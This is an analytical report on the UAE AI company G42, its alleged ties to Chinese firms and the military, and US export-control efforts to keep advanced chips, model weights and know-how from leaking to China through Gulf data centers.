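# G42's ties to China and the risk of technology leaks from AI data centers hosted abroad

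## What G42 is and how technology can leak from a host country

G42 is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It builds data centers, rents out computing power and develops AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and intelligence about that relationship made US officials wary of it. Microsoft took a minority stake in 2024 all the same, and since July 2026 G42 has been able to receive advanced US AI chips without an export license. (Advanced here means processors such as Nvidia's GB300 that are powerful enough to fall under US export controls.)

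The worry in Washington is diversion, meaning the transfer of controlled technology to a user or use that the exporting government has not allowed. The UAE is a host country for US chips and models, so keeping them out of Chinese hands depends partly on what Emirati companies and officials do.

### Why US companies put chips in the Gulf

Electricity is the UAE's main attraction as a host for AI data centers. The consultancy PwC forecast in 2024 that the country would have 26.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2030 and use only 21.2 gigawatts at home. A tenth of that surplus would power about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The brief is the fullest outside account of G42, but the UAE government paid some of the CSIS delegation's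 travel costs, and much of the information about G42 came from the company's own executives.

The second attraction is money, because Abu Dhabi's state funds can both pay for data centers at home and buy stakes in US AI companies.

The evidence that data centers are cheaper and faster to build in the UAE than in the United States is weaker than it first looks. Press reports put the cost of a planned 100-megawatt center in the emirate of Ajman at $272 million, or $2.7 million a megawatt. But the head of the company building it gave an average of $8 million to $12 million a megawatt for a group of its new centers, and the US average is $10 million to $11 million. On speed, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a model in which the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt center, compared with two years in the United States. That was before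 the war with Iran, whose drones and missiles have since hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. If the war delays construction by six months, raises non-computer building costs by a tenth and adds a modest insurance premium, the returns on an Emirati data center probably fall below those on an American one. Construction has continued despite the war. In September 2026, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, described state-backed companies still working on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

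China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the UAE government valued their non-oil trade at $82 billion in 2023. In July 2024 the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang, a couple of months before the United States named the UAE a major defense partner. CSIS author Georgia Adamson told The Cipher Brief that many people in Washington see chip shipments to the Gulf as a possible back door for China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also raises concerns about the theft of US intellectual property and the misuse of advanced models.

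### The G42 group and who controls it

G42 was founded in 2018 and takes its name from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, noted that Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman and controlling shareholder. Tahnoon is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. Capital Brief's *Abu Dhabi unveils AI investment firm, aims to surpass US$100b AUM* describes G42 as part of a $1.5 trillion empire he controls.

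Core42, G42's cloud arm, rents out computing power and runs "sovereign" cloud services, which keep sensitive Emirati data inside the country. Khazna builds and leases data centers. In 2021 G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna and the state telecom company e& owned the other 40 percent, but those shares may have changed since.

MGX is an investment firm that G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded in March 2024 to invest in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and AI software. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, with Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, as vice chairman and G42's chief executive on the board, according to The Edge Malaysia. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that by June 2026 MGX had raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors and had invested in OpenAI and xAI.

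Peng Xiao has run G42 through most of the events relevant to this report. He was still group chief executive in late October 2026, when he appeared at a Dubai conference (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). He gave up US citizenship to become an Emirati. He also sits on the council that makes Abu Dhabi's AI policy, according to Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's profile of him, *Peng Xiao*, so he helps write the policy G42 works under.

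Outsiders have some view of G42 from within through its board. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Egon Durban of the US investment firm Silver Lake as members of the board that met at the end of 2025. They serve alongside Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi, who are also on MGX's board. Directors learn what management brings to the board, but they do not see who is logged in to a server.

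### Four routes out

The simplest way for technology to leak is for someone to ship the chips to another country. Suppose a company in Dubai orders 200 servers for a data center it says it is fitting out, then sells 50 of them to a trader who ships them to Shenzhen. The buyer has to lie about the end user (the party that finally receives and uses the item), and the host's customs service has to help or fail to inspect the shipment. The UAE is a major shipping hub, which makes such cargo easier to hide. Still, this is the easiest of the four kinds of leak to detect. A missing server leaves an empty rack and a serial number with no matching machine, so anyone who can enter the building and count the servers has a good chance of noticing.

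Counting chips does not help with the second route, in which the chips stay in the host country and a rival rents them. Most customers use cloud services remotely in this way. A Chinese AI developer might set up a subsidiary in a third country, rent several thousand chips in Abu Dhabi for three months, train a model and download it. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* treats the loss of this computing power, or compute, as a problem equal to the loss of the chips. The rival gets much the same benefit for as long as the contract lasts. A host allows this by knowingly accepting the customer or by doing too little customer screening, which means checking who the customers are, who owns them and what they compute.

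Rented compute leaves traces in contracts, payments and usage logs, but the operator holds nearly all of them. G42 executives told CSIS that foreign governments can obtain data from the cloud service Core42 built with Microsoft but cannot read it because it is encrypted. They presented this as protection for data such as Emirati health records. The encryption would presumably also make it harder for a US inspector to learn what a tenant was computing.

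The third route is the copying of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To serve a model from Abu Dhabi, a US company has to load the weights onto machines there, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying to train it. The thief could be a technician with administrator rights or a hacking team that never enters the country. The host can make the theft possible just by giving the wrong person access or defending its network too weakly. Copying doesn't affect the original file, so the owner may find out only from network logs, if the intruder left them intact, or from a competitor's model that behaves oddly like its own.

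There is little evidence about how strong Emirati defenses are. CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Its security looked consistent with normal commercial practice, including more than 100 controls from a US government catalog, but they could not verify G42's broader claims. Commercial security mainly addresses crime and privacy, not a determined attack by a state. The CSIS brief cites an analysis by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights takes much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers have today, in the UAE or the United States. Technology can also leak through legitimate customers. Xiao said in 2023 that once data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore."

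Know-how is the hardest of the four to trace. An engineer might spend two years in Abu Dhabi learning to keep a cluster of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips running, then take a job in Shanghai. Joint projects and shared software can also transfer know-how without anyone changing employer. The host may do no more than let the same people work with both sides, and the transfer usually leaves no evidence and breaks no law.

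The telecom company e& is an example of such contact. In March 2022 it launched a cloud computing platform for 5G networks with Huawei, months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024 it signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that extended to data centers, and that October it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. e& also held 40 percent of Khazna, which builds for Microsoft. CSIS could not tell how far Huawei's work might touch US-operated facilities. None of this is evidence of a leak, but a leak would be hard to notice in this kind of setting. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that Emirati developers have also experimented with model designs derived from those of the Chinese company Alibaba. In that case the knowledge flows into the UAE, and the risk arises only if engineers share improvements in return.

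### Willing, careless and penetrated hosts

The same leak can come from different kinds of host. A willing host knows who the real user is and helps them. A careless host doesn't want to leak anything but skips the checks that would have caught the leak. A penetrated host may do every check its contracts require and still lose the technology to spies, hackers or a bribed employee.

Each kind of host needs a different remedy. Threatening to cut off chips might restrain a willing host, and audits or stricter contract terms can correct a careless one. These measures do little for a penetrated host, which needs better security and may need US help to get it. The cases are hard to tell apart from outside. If a Chinese company is found using an Emirati data center through a shell customer, the operator may have arranged it or may have asked too few questions, and the paperwork could look the same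 either way.

G42's ownership makes independent oversight harder. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In many countries, a security service would monitor a company holding sensitive foreign technology, and the two would have separate bosses. It is not obvious which Emirati institution would stop Sheikh Tahnoon if he wanted to pass something on, though he would also have unusual power to prevent leaks if he wanted to.

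Deliberately leaking technology would put G42's supply of US chips at risk, and it has no comparable substitute for them. Emirati officials made this point to the CSIS delegation, and one said the country had put all its eggs in the American basket. This is a serious incentive not to leak, but its strength depends on the chance of getting caught, so it should deter the resale of servers more than it deters a quiet rental or a copied file. The incentives to prevent careless leaks are weaker. A G42 executive complained to the same delegation that compliance had made costs too high and that the company was losing customers to less strict competitors. An operator in that position has a commercial reason to ask customers fewer questions, even if nobody at the top wants a leak.

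### Export licensing and the October 2023 chip rule

The main US tool against these leaks is the export license, which is government permission for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, grants the licenses and enforces both.

The destination's country group partly determines how strictly BIS treats an export. Group A:5 is among the most favored and includes many close US allies. The D groups cover countries that raise specific concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Until July 2026, the UAE was in D:3 and D:4. One Emirati official complained to CSIS about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors."

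License requirements also depend on who receives the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations for which specified items require a license. According to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), the most common policy for license applications is a presumption of denial. A listing does not automatically extend to legally separate subsidiaries or sister companies, so an operator that only checks customers' names against the list can miss a listed company's affiliate.

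The UAE came under US chip controls through a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in October 2023, effective November 17. BIS had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the license requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in one of two favored groups, A:5 and A:6. BIS said it was concerned that chips would be diverted from those countries to China. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* cites the UAE as an example. The UAE was covered because it was in D:4, a missile-related list that BIS was now using as a rough guide to the risk of chip diversion.

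BIS would presume approval of license applications for countries like the UAE, because the requirement was not meant as a ban. If the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, however, BIS would presume denial. In the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS said the wider requirement would give it more visibility for monitoring and enforcement. BIS has since revised its review policy for certain chips, most recently in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

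The 2023 rule directly addresses only one of the four routes, the onward shipment of chips. It also requires a license to send chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, because BIS feared that Chinese firms would set up data centers abroad and train models there. But a Chinese company that rents time from an Emirati operator receives no chip, and BIS only asked for public comment on rented computing. The rule controls hardware, so it does not cover copied weights. US law can treat the release of controlled know-how to a foreign national as a "deemed export", but BIS left such releases out of the chip license requirement.

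BIS can fill some of these gaps by attaching conditions to a license that go beyond the general rule. Documents that G42 showed CSIS listed inspections, record keeping, computer security monitoring, restrictions on dealings with Entity List companies and a duty to report violations to BIS. But these conditions last only as long as the license requirement does. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into group A:5 and gave approved companies license-free access through the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Just Security pointed out that this also ended the limits on Chinese remote access, because they had existed only as terms of the licenses.

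## G42's Chinese partners and the 2022 intelligence about Huawei

G42's links to China are older than G42. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, spent 15 years as chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a technology company in Virginia, and in 2015 became head of an Emirati firm called Pegasus. The parent company, DarkMatter, was a surveillance business that had hired former US intelligence officials. (The Israeli spyware of the same name has no connection to Xiao's firm.)

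Using Chinese corporate records, the news site The Wire China reported in November 2023 that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as its executive director. It is unclear what the subsidiary did. In 2017 Pegasus and Huawei agreed to develop "smart city" and public safety technology together. *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023), a New York Times investigation, describes this as surveillance technology for police forces.

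All this happened before G42 was founded in 2018, but some of the same people went on to work for G42 companies. The general manager of one of G42's Chinese subsidiaries also held a supervisory post at the Pegasus subsidiary. Zhou Xiaodong, who like Xiao had worked at both MicroStrategy and Pegasus, became chief technology officer of Presight, the G42 company that sells data analysis and surveillance tools to governments. US officials told Mazzetti and Wong that intelligence agencies had looked closely at Presight, some of whose software is nearly identical to products popular with Chinese police. The resemblance may be a sign that technology was coming into the UAE from China.

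### The ToTok app

ToTok, a messaging and calling app, became popular in the UAE in 2019. US intelligence agencies concluded that the Emirati government was using it to track users' movements and conversations. According to a US assessment from that year, the data went to Pax AI, another company that Xiao ran. ToTok's representatives denied that the app was built for spying.

ToTok executives said the app used technology from Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology, a company founded by two former Huawei executives. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a digital watchdog group at the University of Toronto, thinks G42 also absorbed some of Yeecall's staff and assets. Huawei promoted ToTok, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies US policy in the Middle East.

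These accounts describe alleged spying for Abu Dhabi and contain no allegation that users' data went to Beijing. If the US assessment is right, ToTok is evidence that companies linked to Xiao would use a consumer product to do secret intelligence work for the Emirati state. That is a reason to be careful with G42's assurances about what happens on its servers, but it is a different problem from passing technology to China.

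### Genetic testing and vaccines

G42's work with the Chinese genomics company BGI began in 2020, when G42 helped distribute BGI's COVID-19 tests and announced a joint laboratory for detecting the virus. The Emirati government then donated tens of thousands of the tests to Nevada. The Associated Press reported at the time that US officials had warned the state not to use them, fearing that the Chinese government could collect Americans' genetic information through the tests.

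G42 and BGI were still working together in March 2023, when they partnered on a program to sequence the genomes of Emiratis. That same month, the US Commerce Department put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that their collection and analysis of genetic data would contribute to surveillance by the Chinese government.

Two officials told Mazzetti and Wong about intelligence reports warning that G42's dealings with Chinese firms could give Beijing the genetic data of millions of Americans. The Blaze, a US news site, soon retold this warning as a claim that G42 may already have handed over the data, but nothing in their article supports that.

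G42's vaccine work with the state-owned drug company Sinopharm looks more ordinary. The two companies began a large clinical trial in 2020 and later formed a joint venture to make the vaccine in the Gulf. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the Abu Dhabi production on a visit in March 2021, so the partnership clearly mattered to Beijing, but it was conducted openly.

### Huawei equipment in G42's data centers

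G42's reliance on Chinese hardware is the best documented of its ties to China, because the company has admitted most of it. The CIA and other US agencies had pointed out that Chinese companies, including Huawei, helped build the infrastructure of G42's computing systems. When the New York Times asked about this in 2023, a senior G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, spoke of moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware." He said that in late 2022 G42 had begun talking to Microsoft about a replacement. G42 was therefore still relying on Chinese hardware in 2022, when, according to later reports, US agencies received their most serious intelligence about the company.

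US officials worried that a Chinese supplier working on the same networks as American companies could spy on those companies. A supplier's engineers may get privileged access when they install equipment, fix faults or update software. No public account describes a theft at G42 through this kind of access. G42 later promised to remove the Huawei equipment, which would reduce future risk but not recover anything already copied.

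### Subsidiaries, stakes and research links

G42 also owned companies in China and bought shares in others. Most of the evidence comes from corporate records and commercial databases that The Wire China searched. These are good evidence of ownership and job titles, but not of what the companies exchanged.

| Chinese company | Date | G42's tie | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGears (3D printing) | 2019 | Investment; Xiao is vice chairman | WireScreen database for Xiao's post |
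| Jollychic (online shopping) | 2019 | Investment | The Wire China |
| G42 Shanghai Investment | After 2018 | Subsidiary | Corporate records |
| Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | After 2018 | Subsidiary | Corporate records |
| Tongdun Technology (data analysis) | By March 2023 | Presight's cooperation agreement with its Singapore arm | The Wire China |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 2023 | $100 million stake through G42's 42X fund | PitchBook database; Bloomberg |
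| JD Industrial Products (industrial supplies) | 2023 | Investment through 42X | PitchBook database |

The ByteDance stake is probably among G42's least important Chinese ties as a risk for technology leaks, although it got the most attention in Washington. A hundred million dollars buys a tiny share of a company that size, and a small shareholder has no particular reason to hand over technology.

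The staff links are harder to judge. Zhang Xiaoping, who ran both Chinese subsidiaries and was G42's chief investment officer, had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 over its alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs. The 42X fund hired a former JD.com executive to run its Shanghai office. Such hires bring contacts and experience to G42, and could in principle take some back to Chinese companies. But a former job is weak evidence of current loyalty, and G42 would naturally hire people who knew Chinese technology companies, because two of its main tasks in China were finding and managing investments.

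Research links are the weakest of the listed ties. In a January 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) pointed to a research agreement that G42 signed in June 2023 with Petuum, a US company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University and counted the Chinese company Tencent among its early investors. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, helped lead an AI university in Abu Dhabi with Xiao, and that university had ties to Chinese universities that the United States treats as military end users. The committee also listed joint projects between a G42 research institute and Song-Chun Zhu, a scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and set up a state-backed AI laboratory in Beijing.

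These are mostly indirect connections. They may be real, but they don't show that any particular technology was transferred. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, nevertheless opened the letter by asserting that G42 works extensively with China's military and intelligence services. Most of the letter's footnotes cite news articles, and the rest of the case relies on documents that the committee said it had reviewed but did not attach. G42 categorically denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry, according to Space War, a military news site. In the same statement, which The National (2024) also covered, G42 said its business ties were part of a worldwide network of partnerships.

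Mazzetti and Wong point out that intelligence agencies have difficulty telling whether a foreign company with Chinese business partners is also connected to China's military. G42 had many such partners, and the public evidence up to this point was nearly all about relationships. The missile allegation differs because it concerns a specific transfer.

### The missile software

On October 25, 2025, Demetri Sevastopulo reported in the Financial Times on intelligence that US agencies had obtained in 2022. According to that intelligence, G42 had supplied technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly went to Huawei.

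G42 supplied technology that included software for optimizing the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary of the article, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Such software can increase a missile's range without a new engine. A long-range missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so its range depends a good deal on its path. It can climb into thin air, where there is less drag, and come down on the target from above. Better calculations of when to climb and turn leave it with more speed at the end. Similar calculations are useful for drones and civilian aircraft, so the software counts as dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. US officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

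The story's central claim has more sources than its details. *Big Expose* (2025), an India.com summary, cites six people familiar with the matter as saying that G42 provided technology which China used to extend its missiles' range. Only two people said that Huawei was the recipient. Middle East Eye cites two sources for the missile types and two for the description of the software. The same two people may or may not have supplied all of these details.

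All six sources were apparently describing the same intelligence, so they are good evidence that US agencies had it and took it seriously, but much weaker evidence that it was correct. Nobody has published the underlying reports. US officials varied in how cautious they were about the intelligence and disagreed about whether G42 knew that its technology would help the Chinese military. Even the nature of the technology is uncertain beyond the mention of software, as The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) acknowledged despite its headline.

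G42 rejected the story as "false and defamatory allegations" and questioned the sources' motives. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Washington was then deciding whether to let G42 buy advanced chips, and an official who opposed the sale would have had a reason to talk to a reporter. Such an official could still have been telling the truth. In the remarks that The Week quoted, G42 did not say whether it had ever supplied software to Huawei.

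Later accounts made the allegation sound more certain than it was. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, did call G42's involvement "unconfirmed", though it recommended that the government consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. But Senate Banking Democrats cited the Financial Times article in *American National Security For Sale*, a 2026 staff report, when they wrote that US intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology" that enhanced China's missiles. The summaries by Middle East Eye, The Week, India.com and FDD do not mention an American origin for the technology.

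### Know-how from an unknown source

Whether the software was American matters because Huawei was on the Entity List by 2022, so anyone sending it US software would normally have needed a US license. Software written by an Emirati company would generally have fallen outside those rules, unless it contained enough American technology to be covered. Middle East Eye reported that the UAE may not have broken any laws. This would make sense if the software was Emirati or came from a third country, but it could also mean that US officials did not know enough to say.

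Based on the public evidence, the allegation is that know-how, possibly not American, leaked before G42 promised Washington anything about its Chinese partners. It is not evidence that G42 resold US chips or broke a commitment. FDD's proposal to suspend transfers would have punished G42 for something that may have been legal and that the company had not promised to stop.

The transfer still bears on G42's judgment. Gordon noted that the United States had sanctioned Huawei in 2020 over alleged close ties to China's military. Unless the transfer took place in G42's first year or two, the company's managers had good reason to expect that flight software given to Huawei might reach China's armed forces. G42 was a willing source if they knew it would, and careless if they did not ask. Carelessness would be nearly as worrying, because G42 would later have to decide which customers could rent thousands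 of advanced chips.

Any contribution by G42 to China's missile program may have been modest. A former senior CIA expert on the Chinese military told the Financial Times that during the 2010s China built and delivered missiles, including the PL-15 and PL-17, that overtook their American equivalents in range and target-finding technology. G42 did not exist for most of that decade. Whatever it supplied would have improved weapons that were already very good, and no public source gives a figure for the added range.

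US agencies apparently learned of the alleged transfer by spying. No inspection of G42's buildings would have found it. The agencies can therefore sometimes detect a leak of know-how, but they seem to have detected this one only after the technology had gone, and the public didn't hear about it for another three years.

### The Emirati state's military ties to China

The intelligence about G42 alarmed Washington partly because it added to other reports about the UAE. "Intel was flashing red," one former US official told the Financial Times, and said that G42 and the country were coming under China's influence. US scrutiny of the company had grown out of concern about the UAE. In 2020 the United States agreed to sell the UAE its F-35 stealth fighter to encourage the country to normalize relations with Israel. US officials wanted to keep China from getting the aircraft's technology, and Mazzetti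 and Wong report that agencies began looking more closely at Xiao and G42 around that time.

The best-known dispute is about Khalifa Port, north of the city of Abu Dhabi and near an air base that US forces use. In 2021 US intelligence agencies warned that China appeared to be building a military facility there, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China and the Middle East* (2024), a report to Congress. American officials showed the Emiratis satellite images. The UAE said the Chinese shipping company COSCO was doing ordinary commercial construction, but announced that it would stop the work. Classified US documents leaked in 2023 indicated that work resumed about a year after that announcement. A more recent Middle East Eye article reported that the United States was still monitoring Chinese activity at a port in the UAE.

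A second allegation became public only in late 2025. Two former senior US officials said that, around 2020, US agencies had assessed that Chinese military personnel were staying at Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi. According to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, the United States began collecting more information after the Emiratis refused its officials entry to part of the base. The former officials feared that the Chinese could spy on US forces from there, but would not say how the agencies knew about the personnel or what the personnel were doing. It is unclear whether any Chinese personnel remain at the base. The Emirati and Chinese embassies did not respond to questions. This allegation is weaker than the port allegation because it relies on two anonymous sources who described no evidence.

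The UAE and China have also cooperated openly. At arms fairs in 2021, a joint UAE-China science and technology laboratory displayed drones that Emirati developers had made with the Chinese arms manufacturer NORINCO, according to C4ISRNET (2022). This could matter for the missile story because drones also need flight software, so G42 was not the only possible channel for that kind of knowledge. In March 2022, Congress ordered US intelligence agencies to assess the two countries' cooperation in defense and technology. Roll Call (2022) reported that lawmakers also wanted the agencies to re-examine their earlier assurances that the UAE had adequate safeguards for American military technology. The F-35 sale stalled under the Biden administration, whose top Middle East diplomat, Barbara Leaf, told senators in August 2022 that China was among the reasons.

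The Chinese and Emirati air forces have trained together every year since 2023 in the Falcon Shield exercise. The first two exercises took place in Xinjiang, in western China, and the Emirati pilots brought French-made Mirage 2000-9 fighters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted that China may have learned something useful about Mirages, which Taiwan also flies. For the third exercise, China sent J-10C fighters and a KJ-500 radar plane to the UAE, according to Defence Security Asia's *Falcon Shield 2025*. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman afterwards called the series a "signature project" (Associated Press of Pakistan, *China-UAE joint air force training promotes practical cooperation*). In *Replacing the United States with China?*, Guzansky (2026) took the fourth exercise, held in 2026, as a further sign that security ties between the two countries were becoming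 institutional.

### How much the state's conduct says about G42

The UAE government's attitude to China, including its military exercises, is better evidence about G42 than it would be about a private company with independent owners, because Sheikh Tahnoon is both national security adviser and chairman of G42. If Chinese soldiers were living on an Emirati base, he presumably knew. Marczak has described the companies around Sheikh Tahnoon as "master classes in blending state power and business."

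But the exercises provide little evidence about leaks. The UAE holds them in the open and probably wants Washington to notice. David Des Roches, a US defense scholar whom the Commission quoted, thinks the Emiratis are showing the United States that they have other options. *The United Arab Emirates and Sino-American Competition* (Samaan, 2022) similarly described the country's ties with China as a way to diversify its foreign policy while it still relied heavily on US security guarantees. A government with that strategy could train with the Chinese air force and still guard American chips carefully, because it needs both relationships.

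The port is more informative than the air exercises about whether G42 will keep its later promises, because it involved a commitment. The UAE said it would stop the construction, and leaked US documents indicate that work later resumed. If the documents were right and the work was military, the Emirati government made a promise to Washington under pressure and did not keep it. Both conditions are uncertain, however, and the UAE has always maintained that the port was commercial.

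Chinese military personnel in the country would also give Beijing more opportunities to recruit G42's employees or break into its networks.

Good behavior by G42 would not resolve concerns about the UAE as a whole. The telecom company e&, then called Etisalat, hired Huawei to build 5G towers in 2019, and the UAE's ties with Huawei deepened through more deals in 2023 and early 2024, according to the Washington Institute. CSIS therefore urged US officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate its other technology companies from China in AI.

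## Warnings from Washington and the pledge to drop Chinese suppliers, 2023 to early 2024

The Biden administration began pressing G42 in private. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. When Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington that June, US officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners. He agreed to the conditions, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* retells in detail.

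Mazzetti and Wong reported that US officials had raised the possibility of sanctions alongside these demands, and the Journal later wrote that Washington had discussed putting G42 on the Entity List. A listing would probably have ended G42's AI plans, which depended on Nvidia chips. Washington could also offer G42 the US licenses it had needed since November 2023 to import advanced chips.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo both discussed the company with the Emiratis on trips to Abu Dhabi that year. The administration wanted G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies and government agencies, and was also concerned about the company's leadership. The CIA had written a classified profile of Peng Xiao, though its conclusions are unclear.

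G42's American partners may have known little about this. Andrew Feldman runs Cerebras, a Silicon Valley chip company that was building a $100 million supercomputer with G42. He told Mazzetti and Wong that no US official had raised the concerns with him or other officers of his company.

In 2023, G42 and BIS reached an understanding that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Neither side published the terms, so it is hard to say whether G42 kept its word. Outsiders can only compare the company's actions with its public statements.

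### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

Estevez returned to Abu Dhabi, where he toured G42's headquarters and met Sheikh Tahnoon's chief of staff. He left satisfied, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, another summary of the Journal's investigation. But some of his colleagues doubted that G42 was keeping its commitments, and the White House asked the CIA for an independent assessment.

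Burns gave the job to John (Jonny) Gannon, who had worked at the CIA for more than two decades and held a rank equivalent to that of a two-star general. Gannon took a cover post at the US embassy and ran the CIA's station in Abu Dhabi. He examined G42's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Xiao told him Americans could have access to G42's data centers and employees.

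Burns introduced Gannon to Sheikh Tahnoon as someone working to free hostages taken in the October 7 attack on Israel, so Gannon and Tahnoon met after Washington had made its demands. Gannon therefore probably had more to do with how G42 carried out the pledge than with its decision to make one.

His role soon went beyond intelligence gathering. For more than six months he told Sheikh Tahnoon what G42 had to do to get American technology. When US intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared.

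G42 may have fixed each problem once it knew about it, as a company with many old contracts and a sincere new policy might. But the hints also told G42 which of its dealings US intelligence could see. A company that wanted to keep a Chinese relationship could have used them to hide it better, and Washington would have seen much the same result. In either case, some of what Xiao promised was untrue or incomplete when US agencies checked it.

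Gannon's position also made him less independent than an auditor. National Security Council officials who supported cooperation generally distrusted the CIA analysts' assessments, so they called Gannon for his personal opinion and told him what to pass on to Sheikh Tahnoon. In June 2024 he flew to Washington with Sheikh Tahnoon on an Emirati royal family jet. He has since left the CIA and now helps American businesspeople in the Emirates. He was judging G42 while also coaching it and carrying messages for officials who wanted the deal to work, though none of this shows that he slanted his reports.

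A July 2026 commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued that the CIA had watched G42 closely and confirmed nothing beyond normal business with China. It said G42 got its chips by replacing Chinese equipment with equipment from the American company Cisco, and that national security was a pretext for unfair competition. The commentary leaves out the facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, but it is right that no public account of the mission describes G42 passing US technology to China.

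### From a newspaper report to a public pledge

The pressure became public on November 27, 2023, when the New York Times published Mazzetti and Wong's article. In the first week of December, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. Confino (2023) described the announcement as a promise to cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and wind down relationships with other Chinese partners that might pose security risks.

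Xiao said G42 could not "do much more" with its previous Chinese partners, which could mean ending current projects or just not starting new ones. He gave no deadline and named no one who would check G42's compliance.

In his letter of January 3, 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher asked Raimondo to examine whether G42 and 13 related companies belonged on the Entity List. Ten of the 13 were in mainland China or Hong Kong, and five of those had DarkMatter in their names. DarkMatter had broken up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. Gallagher wanted a detailed explanation by February 2 for any company that Commerce decided not to list.

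In its letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also warned that hardware and software from US companies such as Microsoft and Dell were at significant risk of being diverted to G42's affiliates in China. It argued that G42's computing would help the genomics company BGI analyze data it had collected from Americans, including pregnant women. It also raised the possibility that Huawei could use advanced hardware and cloud services remotely through partners like G42, which a ban on Chinese suppliers would not prevent.

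The letter presented these mainly as risks and gave no example of G42 diverting a US product. The committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), said that a Chinese scientist linked to G42 "stole" US military-funded research from the University of California, Los Angeles. The letter itself said only that he had worked on such research while taking part in a Chinese government talent program, which is a serious conflict of interest but not theft.

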